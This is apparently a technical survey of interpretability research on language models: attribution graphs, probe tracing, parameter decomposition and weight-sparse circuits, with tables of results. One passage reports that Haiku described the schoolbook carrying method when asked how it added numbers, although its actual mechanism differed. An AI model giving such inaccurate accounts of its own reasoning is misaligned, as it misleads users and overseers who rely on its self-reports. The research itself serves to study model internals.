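This is a sum over walks, like the path measure for recurrent networks, but it ignores the signs of the contributions, so it misses cases where they cancel. Keeping only the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output typically removes nine in ten nodes, but hundreds can remain.

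### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study of Haiku, traces how the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers read texts on which each important feature was active, labeled the features, and grouped them by hand. Dallas features fed Texas features, and features for the word "capital" fed features that promote the names of capitals. Both routes led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step recall with a shortcut.

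The researchers then tested this account in the original model by inhibiting groups of features, setting them to negative multiples of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those that promote capitals mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

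For a more specific test, the researchers ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a corresponding group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features carry the identity of the state to a later step that looks up its capital. Similar swaps worked for some places that are not US states, but they required stronger interventions.

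In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum, while another works out its last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The paths combine to give 95. Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier studies of other models had found similar shortcuts. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, so its explanation would not have revealed this mechanism.

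The features that respond to pairs of digits are a necessary intermediate step. Suppose a feature reads a weighted sum of separate signals for the two numbers. Its readings for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it passes its threshold on both sums that equal 5, it must also pass on at least one of the other two, which don't equal 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the separate signals.

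### How well the graphs predict interventions

The addition experiments also show how coarse these accounts are. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which kept the tens digit, as the graph predicts, and ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph correctly showed which path would change, but not what the new digit would be.

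The published tests are also fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Their procedure fixes the MLP outputs within that range, so some of the predicted changes in other features are bound to occur. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

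Broader tests gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers, so a long chain of features is less trustworthy than a single edge.

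### Where the task comes in

A researcher can build an attribution graph without labels, a contrasting prompt or a list of intermediate quantities. The researcher specifies what to explain by choosing a prompt and an output token, and interprets the parts of the graph later, when naming the groups. Attribution graphs therefore require the researcher to specify less in advance than probing or patching does, but more than clustering by weights does.

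Lindsey and colleagues argue that a linear probe can test a hypothesis, but that finding the right hypothesis is often harder. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They report that a trained reader could usually understand a successful graph in one or two hours. They did not compare the graphs with other methods in a blind test.

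Naming the features can introduce errors. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could run the model on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. This revealed mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had thought that the feature for 6 + 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. No such complete test exists for features about refusal or famous people.

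### What the graphs leave out

The graphs show what information attention heads move between tokens, but not why the heads attend to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but omits the important step, which is that attention goes to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" before. In GPT-2's name circuit, most of the known heads help steer the name movers' attention, so an attribution graph would probably miss much of that circuit. The researchers' interventions cannot explain where heads attend either, because they also hold attention patterns fixed.

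Error nodes have no inputs, so they can hide the computation that came before them. When Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model's answer may depend on one of them staying off. Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. Finding this mechanism still required contrasting inputs, in this case prompts about Michael Jordan and prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

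Each graph also covers just one prompt, and the features may be too specific to compare easily across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

They also calculated prompt-independent weights between features. Many of the largest weights connected features that are never active together, so these weights had no effect, like the silent unit in the toy network. Weighting connections by how often both features are active made them easier to interpret, but this can discard real inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it. The approach worked better on addition, where they could restrict the weights to features active on sums.

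### Grouping features with targeted prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by fixed rules instead of by hand. Its "probes" are short prompts, not linear classifiers. For the Dallas question, a language model picks out the main concepts and writes roughly five prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method then records where each feature in the graph is most active on these prompts.

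This helps, for example, with a feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B that is active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the other prompts, it is active on "is", "the" or "as", and most strongly just before "capital". The rules therefore label it as promoting the word "capital". Other features are labeled as responding to one word, to several related words, or diffusely across a sentence. Features with the same role and name form a group.

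For the Dallas graph, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. These features carried 53 per cent of the influence from the input tokens to the output, compared with 30 per cent for the 21 features in a published human annotation. Because the automatic groups contain far more features, the higher figure does not show that they are better.

Swaps are a more useful test. In each swap, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one of the other 49 states and amplified the groups for Texas, leaving attention free to change. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. No swap worked with random features, and at most six worked with the most influential features chosen regardless of label. Human labels existed only for the Texas side, so the comparison between automatic and human groups is partial.

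The table shows the success rates for swaps between all pairs in four sets of questions. A swap counts as successful if the first word or word fragment of the new answer appears in the continuation.

| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
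| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These are best-case rates, because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. With all three groups at the default strength, the success rate for states was 31.4 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for random features. The groups contain relevant features, but their labels alone are not enough to choose a combination and strength that work.

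The automatic method also brings in the task earlier, because the choice of concepts affects the prompts and the possible names. *Circuit Oracle* (2026) automates more of the reading by letting AI agents query attribution graphs. On three tasks, including finding spurious features behind probes, the agents roughly matched or outperformed task-specific methods that did not use the graphs.

### Tracing a probe's score

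A graph that ends at the next token can miss information that the model represents but does not express. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces the graph back from the score of a linear probe. The probe's direction is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones, and its score is the dot product of this direction with the residual stream. The graph shows which features produced that score on a given prompt.

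They built probe graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with ordinary next-token graphs for the same prompts. They then removed the features found only in the probe graph, only in the next-token graph, or in both.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
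| Only in the probe graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next-token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The experiment by Palit and colleagues confirms that many features can affect a probe's reading without changing the next token. They conclude that the model represents concepts and chooses tokens through separable mechanisms, which is a stronger claim than the results support. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph hardly changes the probe's score, but this is expected, because the method had already judged those features unimportant for the probe. The shared features also matter more to both scores than those found only in the probe graph, especially for truthfulness.

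The graphs also help check what a probe responds to. For toxicity, two features in the first layer predicted much of the score. One responds to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. The probe may therefore depend more on offensive words than on harmful intent. For sentiment, the most informative feature was active on 87 of 100 prompts, but about equally on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to mark film reviews in general.

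Palit and colleagues tested whether a graph's shape predicts how accurate the probe is. They took 35 measurements of the graphs, such as the density of edges and how concentrated the influence is, and averaged them over 100 prompts for each concept and layer. A regression model based on decision trees used these averages to predict accuracy on held-out combinations of concept and layer. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual accuracy and explained 84 per cent of the variance. Predicting each layer's average accuracy across concepts gave a rank correlation of only 0.08. Layers where the probe was more accurate tended to have graphs in which a few nodes carried most of the influence.

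This test is easier than it looks because the held-out layers usually had neighbours from the same concept in the training data. In the plotted examples, graphs at adjacent layers overlapped by about 90 per cent from the middle of the network onwards. The model could therefore do well by predicting an accuracy close to that of a similar training graph. A fairer baseline would predict each layer's accuracy from the neighbouring layers of the same concept.

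Holding out a whole concept avoids this problem. In Gemma, the rank correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 depending on the concept, so the link between shape and accuracy may not hold in other models. Palit and colleagues suggest that a graph's shape could show, without a probe, how well a model represents a concept, but each graph starts from a probe direction, which requires labelled examples.

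## A small language model split into weight components

Attribution graphs rely on a transcoder in place of the model's MLPs and leave attention patterns unexplained. Parameter decomposition splits up the model's own weights instead, including those of its attention heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

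*W* ≈ Σ *b*_c *a*_cᵀ

Subcomponent *c* measures the incoming activations along direction *a*_c and writes the result along direction *b*_c. Unlike the perpendicular pieces of a singular value decomposition, subcomponents can outnumber both the rows and the columns of the matrix, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition. The subcomponents sum to the matrix, and the aim is for any one input to need only a few of them.

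Two earlier methods had the same aim. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used gradients to estimate which components the network needs for a given input, but each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher had to choose in advance how many would be active. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used rank-one subcomponents instead and tested them by removing random amounts of each, but only in toy models.

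### The training terms

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, adjusts the subcomponents to minimise a weighted sum of five terms. One of them keeps the subcomponents faithful to the original weights. It is the average squared entry, across all the matrices, of the remainder

Δ = *W* − Σ *b*_c *a*_cᵀ

Another term keeps the number of important subcomponents low. A second network, which the researchers train at the same time, gives every subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there. An importance of 0 means that removing all or part of it should leave the output unchanged. The penalty is

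Σ *g*_c^p, averaged over tokens

The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When *p* is 2, an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty, but when *p* is 0.4, it adds about 0.4. By the end of training, the penalty is therefore closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

Two more terms check these importances by removing subcomponents. The researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask,

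*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder Δ always counts as unimportant. Both terms then measure the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output with the masks, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. One term draws every *r* at random. The other is adversarial: it uses gradient ascent to find values of *r* that make the divergence as large as possible.

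The last term encourages simple subcomponents. Being rank-one already keeps them fairly simple, but a single subcomponent can still do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. If *s*_c is the sum of *g*_c^p over all the tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

Σ *s*_c log₂(1 + *s*_c)

Suppose a subcomponent does two jobs, each on 50 different tokens, with an importance of 1 every time. It contributes 100 × log₂(101), or about 666. Splitting the jobs between two subcomponents brings the total to 2 × 50 × log₂(51), or about 567. The penalty on importance is the same in both cases, so only this last term favours separating the jobs.

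### Two subcomponents that cancel

A simpler test, which removes all the unimportant subcomponents at once and checks that the output stays the same, would be too weak. Suppose a weight matrix has a single entry, 1, so that its output equals its input *x*. Someone could split this weight into 1 + 5 − 5, declare only the first part important, and still pass the test.

| Parts left on | Output |
|---|---|
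| All three | *x* |
| 1 | *x* |
| 1 and 5 | 6*x* |
| 1 and −5 | −4*x* |

Removing the 5 and the −5 together changes nothing, so this split passes the simpler test even though the two extra parts are invented. It fails when one stays on without the other.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case. For every training input, someone could invent a component that produces the right output and declare all the others unimportant. Each component run on its own would reproduce the model's output perfectly, but the collection would be a lookup table unrelated to the model's mechanisms. Such a collection would generally fail if the output had to stay right with the unimportant components left on, because other inputs' components would ruin it. Bushnaq and colleagues also need this requirement to combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains one input and a second set explains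 another, both sets together should still give the right output on both inputs.

Random masks would catch the 5 and the −5, but they can miss many small errors that cancel. Suppose 500 unimportant subcomponents each add 0.01 to an output and 500 others each subtract 0.01. Under random masks, the total typically changes by about 0.09. An adversarial search could keep all the positive ones and remove all the negative ones, which would change the total by 5.

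The same calculation shows how an adversarial test can be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms add a little noise to the output, and this noise mostly cancels out. A search could find masks that make the noise add up on one input, even though the model barely uses those mechanisms. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same values of *r* for every text in a batch, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs. They do not have a firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

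### How well the subcomponents reproduce the model

The model has four layers with six attention heads each, and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text, and then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end. On average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at each token.

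The table shows how well different versions predict the next token. The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Version | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0, fully on | 2.94 | 11.8% |
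| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The subcomponents add up to nearly the original model, but the important ones alone perform like a model about a tenth of the way through training. Random masks do better because they leave the unimportant subcomponents on at half strength on average, so those subcomponents do affect performance.

Adversarial masks do much more damage, and the damage grows with the length of the search:

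| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search therefore makes the model worse than uniform guessing by changing only supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Some of this may be the harmless noise described above, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

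The researchers also checked whether the number of subcomponents depends on how many the method may use. In four runs that allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents as the main run, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. The number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number allowed, partly because broad features split into narrower ones.

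The number is stable, but the subcomponents themselves vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions, but only 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Transcoders trained in the usual way, one per layer, scored 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, each subcomponent is one possible description of the weights, and a claim about where a task happens should hold across several runs.

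### Predicting "her" after "The princess lost"

The method finds subcomponents without being given a task. A researcher chooses a task only when they want to explain a particular prediction. For example, after the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this prompt alone, aiming to keep the probability of "her" high with as few subcomponents as possible. They did this once with random and adversarial masks, and once using only the importances themselves as masks.

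| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with importances as masks | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Neither | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two paths. One starts at "princess", passes through two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP, and reaches the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer. This path seems to carry the information that the word is female. Removing its final subcomponent from the full model changed the most likely next word to "his". The other path starts at "lost" and passes through the third layer's MLP, which raises the probability of pronouns after verbs like "lost".

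The larger search kept 160 subcomponents for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". Of these, 95 were also among the 150 kept for the princess prompt, at the same position. A six-subcomponent version for the prince prompt still predicted "his" when the researchers ran it on the princess prompt. They take this as a sign that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

The six subcomponents can produce the right answer, but they are a poor account of how the model does so. They give "her" a much higher probability than the model does, because they leave out the parts that favour other words. The larger set has the same problem when it runs alone. This is partly because the search rewarded a high probability of "her" rather than a match to the original 0.586.

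A second example shows how this can mislead a researcher. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention subcomponents in the second layer from the full model lowered that probability to 0.015, so the model depends on them. But when the researchers removed them from the pruned set and ran the rest with importances as masks, the probability stayed at about 1. With adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in many published circuits, since researchers often find circuits by masking parts of a network without an adversarial check.

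*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces the task earlier, while training the decomposition. It alternates batches of text from a chosen domain with batches of other text, so the choice of domain affects the subcomponents themselves.

### Attention behaviours spread over several heads

The decomposition treats the query weights of all six heads in a layer as one matrix, and does the same for the keys, values and outputs. A subcomponent can therefore belong to several heads. Within one head, the attention score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

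score = Σ (*a*_q · *x*)(*b*_q · *Rb*_k)(*a*_k · *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are the activations at the current and earlier tokens, and *b*_q and *b*_k are the parts of the writing directions that belong to this head. The rotation *R*, an obstacle for the composition score, depends on the distance between the tokens, so Bushnaq and colleagues calculate the middle factor separately for every distance. They calculate it from the weights, but they need data to tell whether a pair usually raises or lowers attention.

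In the second layer, one head gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so a search over whole heads would label it a previous-token head. One pair of subcomponents accounts for much of this attention, but it also directs other heads in the layer to recent tokens. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference.

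The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, nearby in some heads and further back in others. In a third behaviour, which mainly involves two heads, a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" pairs with one key subcomponent for "it" and another that responds most to "there". These pairings pick out phrases such as "it is" and "there seems".

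Removing the previous-token head would therefore disturb several behaviours at once and leave part of each intact elsewhere. The ablation is better evidence for this than the presence of a subcomponent's weights in several heads, which is weak evidence by itself because the method does not encourage a subcomponent to stay in one head.

The previous-token pair is also important on nearly every token, so it is hard to tell whether it is a single mechanism. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant says the method would not easily separate several circuits in a layer if the model used all of them at every position. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this layer's decomposition is somewhat faulty. The layer has only 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 3,709 in the first layer, and those in its MLP interact unusually often.

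### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent does what its description says, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and changed its writing direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as ":o".

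The edit worked, with some side effects on other predictions. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard way of changing a model by training a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but larger ones on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. The researchers say they picked this task because the model has a few subcomponents that deal only with emoticons. The edit is good evidence about one subcomponent, but it doesn't show that most subcomponents are this easy to control.

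### How directly the method reads the weights

Parameter decomposition combines inspection with intervention. It needs no labels, contrasting prompts or chosen behaviour to divide the weights, but the division does not depend on the weights alone. The researchers trained the decomposition on about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount they used to train the model itself. At every training step, they also removed subcomponents and measured the effect on the output, so which subcomponents the method finds depends on what happens when others are missing.

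Going by its published dimensions, the network that assigns the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It uses activations from every layer and every position, including later tokens, because a key at the word "there", for example, may matter only if a verb such as "is" follows and attends to it. A subcomponent's own weights and input are therefore not enough to show when it is important.

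### Transcoders under the same objective

Transcoders are the main alternative, at least for MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLPs with transcoders, and separately with the important subcomponents, and measured how much the loss rose. With the usual training for each method, the subcomponents raised the loss less at every level of sparsity, whether the researchers counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters.

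This comparison favours the subcomponents because they are trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each MLP's output. The researchers therefore retrained the transcoders to match the final output too. In retraining, each transcoder could read either the original residual stream or one that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss when each layer has its own transcoder.

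| Replacement | Tested on the original stream | Tested on the stream with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on the stream with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The subcomponents' advantage disappears when the transcoders run under the conditions they were trained for. With 16 active features per layer, for example, transcoders reading the original stream raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents. But the transcoders fail badly when the conditions change, so they must have partly learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors. The subcomponents are more stable because they are parts of the original matrices and were removed in many different ways during training.

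### Components tied to activations

A model of 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extend parameter decomposition to larger models by tying each weight component to a feature in the activations. A shared encoder, similar to a sparse autoencoder, decides which features are present at a token, and each feature switches on one rank-one component. Training minimises

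average of ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ‖*R* − *R̂*‖²

Here *y* is the weight matrix's original output and *ŷ* is the output of the active components. *R* is the residual stream and *R̂* is its reconstruction from the features. λ sets the balance between the two errors. The encoder allows an average of 32 active components per token. This method drops the ablation terms and no longer requires the components to add up to the original weights. It also computes its training loss at the matrix, without running the rest of the model.

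Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models, the largest being Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. In one test, a language model saw four texts on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and had to pick the odd one out, where random guessing would score 0.2. In another test, they removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how specifically that feature changed. They divided the result by the same measure for randomly chosen components, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

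| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd one out | Tied to activations | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| | Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Specificity of removal | Tied to activations | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| | Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| | Adversarial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method's components were at most slightly easier to interpret than chance would predict. Counting only components with an importance above 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, did not help much on these models. The specificity test may favour the new method because it scores changes in activation features, which that method learns and the adversarial one does not. Training was also shorter, at 2 billion tokens for each method.

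The new method achieves this by dropping the stricter test of whether its components are real. It checks that the active components reproduce a matrix's output when all the others are off, which is the condition the 5 and the −5 satisfied. Cao and colleagues tried adding the ablation terms to the transcoder version, which generally made the results worse. They also point out that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so the line between decomposing weights and decomposing activations is not sharp. In Qwen-3-8B they decomposed only one matrix, the attention output of layer 17.

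GPT-2 small is the only whole model that Cao and colleagues decomposed. They split 72 matrices into 442,368 components and used these to examine the circuit that chooses between two names. Components in duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to the values of inhibition head 8.6, which agrees with the connections that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. Removing one pair of query and key components from the weights of head 8.6 largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. The training used no labels from the circuit, but Cao and colleagues knew which heads to examine. Some components are also less specific than the task requires. For example, one in head 5.5 responds to any token that follows a name, but the circuit needs to identify the token after the name that repeats.

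## Networks trained or pruned to have few connections

Researchers can also train a network to have few connections, so that its graph is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. Over roughly the first half of training, they lowered the number of weights kept, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

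Having so few connections per neuron makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many units. Sparsity also gives the coordinates of the residual stream a meaning they lack in ordinary transformers, because almost any change of coordinates would make the zero weights nonzero. Gao and colleagues could therefore treat single coordinates, or channels, as nodes in a graph, along with neurons and the channels inside attention heads, and treat each nonzero weight as an edge.

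### A circuit for each task

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

The circuit for a task was found by giving every node a switch that applied to all prompts and tokens. A node that was off stayed at its average activation over the training text. Gradient descent then adjusted the switches to lower the task loss while keeping few nodes on. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token.

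At this and other target losses, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task. Keeping fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse, while widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both.

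The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to catch up with dense ones.

The part of a network that pruning finds is easier to read because it is sparse. But pruning, like activation patching, still requires someone to specify the task with a set of examples and a score.

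### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to follow unit by unit. The opening mark and the bracket before it form a single token.

1. In the first MLP, neuron 985 is positive for both kinds of opening mark. Neuron 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Head 82 in attention layer 10 uses the signal from neuron 985 as its key and the signal from neuron 460 as its value.
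3. At the last token, the head's query is always positive, so the head attends to the position with a large key, which is the opening mark.
4. The head copies the value from there. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

If the value is 1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, and the head puts 80 per cent of its attention on the opening mark, it outputs about 0.8 or −0.8. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

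Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value throughout the training text. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query. The query's variation therefore helps a little, but most of its contribution is constant.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers think someone could work out this circuit without task examples. They are less hopeful about doing this for the circuit that determines whether the network closes a flat or a nested list. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the parts they left out of their description have another 1,217.

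The list circuit led to a surprising prediction that the model would treat a long nested list as flat. One head estimates nesting depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the text so far, so the same number of open brackets gives a lower estimate in a longer text. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one among 10. The full sparse model made the predicted mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

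### Circuits that pruning invents

A small circuit that performs the task may still work differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but only some of them did on a third task.

Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled a circuit for it from parts with other uses.

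Another test used sentences that mention two people and end with "him" or "her", which should refer to the first person. In the pruning examples, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of such sentences, so it mostly matched the first name. But many of the circuits from 77 successful pruning runs, each with a different random start, gave the right answer a probability near zero on these sentences.

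Part of the problem is that pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final rescaling step amplifies what remains, and a few weak contributions can determine the answer. Freezing the rescaling at its original values made the circuits much larger but did not reliably make them generalise as the original model does.

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Averages may give more faithful circuits, but with averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The results are evidence against this kind of pruning more than against sparse training. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial masks address a similar weakness.

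### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start from one weight at a time instead of choosing a task. They set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. They then use a language model to generate candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

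To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere and restore it only where the rule holds:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule holds brings the loss down to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not hold should recover almost nothing. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 where it holds and at most 0.25 where it does not, and if it covers no more than half of the text.

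The table shows how many nonzero MLP weights passed when tested on text not used to write the rules. The stricter test requires a reliably high average over ten samples.

| Model | Passed on one sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

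Dense models spread their computation across many more weights, so each weight has a smaller effect that is harder to tell from noise. This could explain part of the gap. The rules also refer only to nearby tokens, and they describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Still, they can correct a label that is too broad. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed to detect numbers in general, but its nine input weights had separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

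### Recovering nested Boolean functions

Sparsity can also help divide a whole network into modules. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained MLPs on Boolean functions built from smaller ones, so they knew which modules to expect. In one function, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and two other outputs depended only on the remaining two inputs.

They first looked for this split after ordinary training. For each input and output, they multiplied the absolute weights along every connecting path and added up the products. The unwanted paths were clearly weaker in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three. The deeper networks still gave every answer correctly, so their unwanted paths may largely have cancelled each other out, which a sum of absolute values cannot show.

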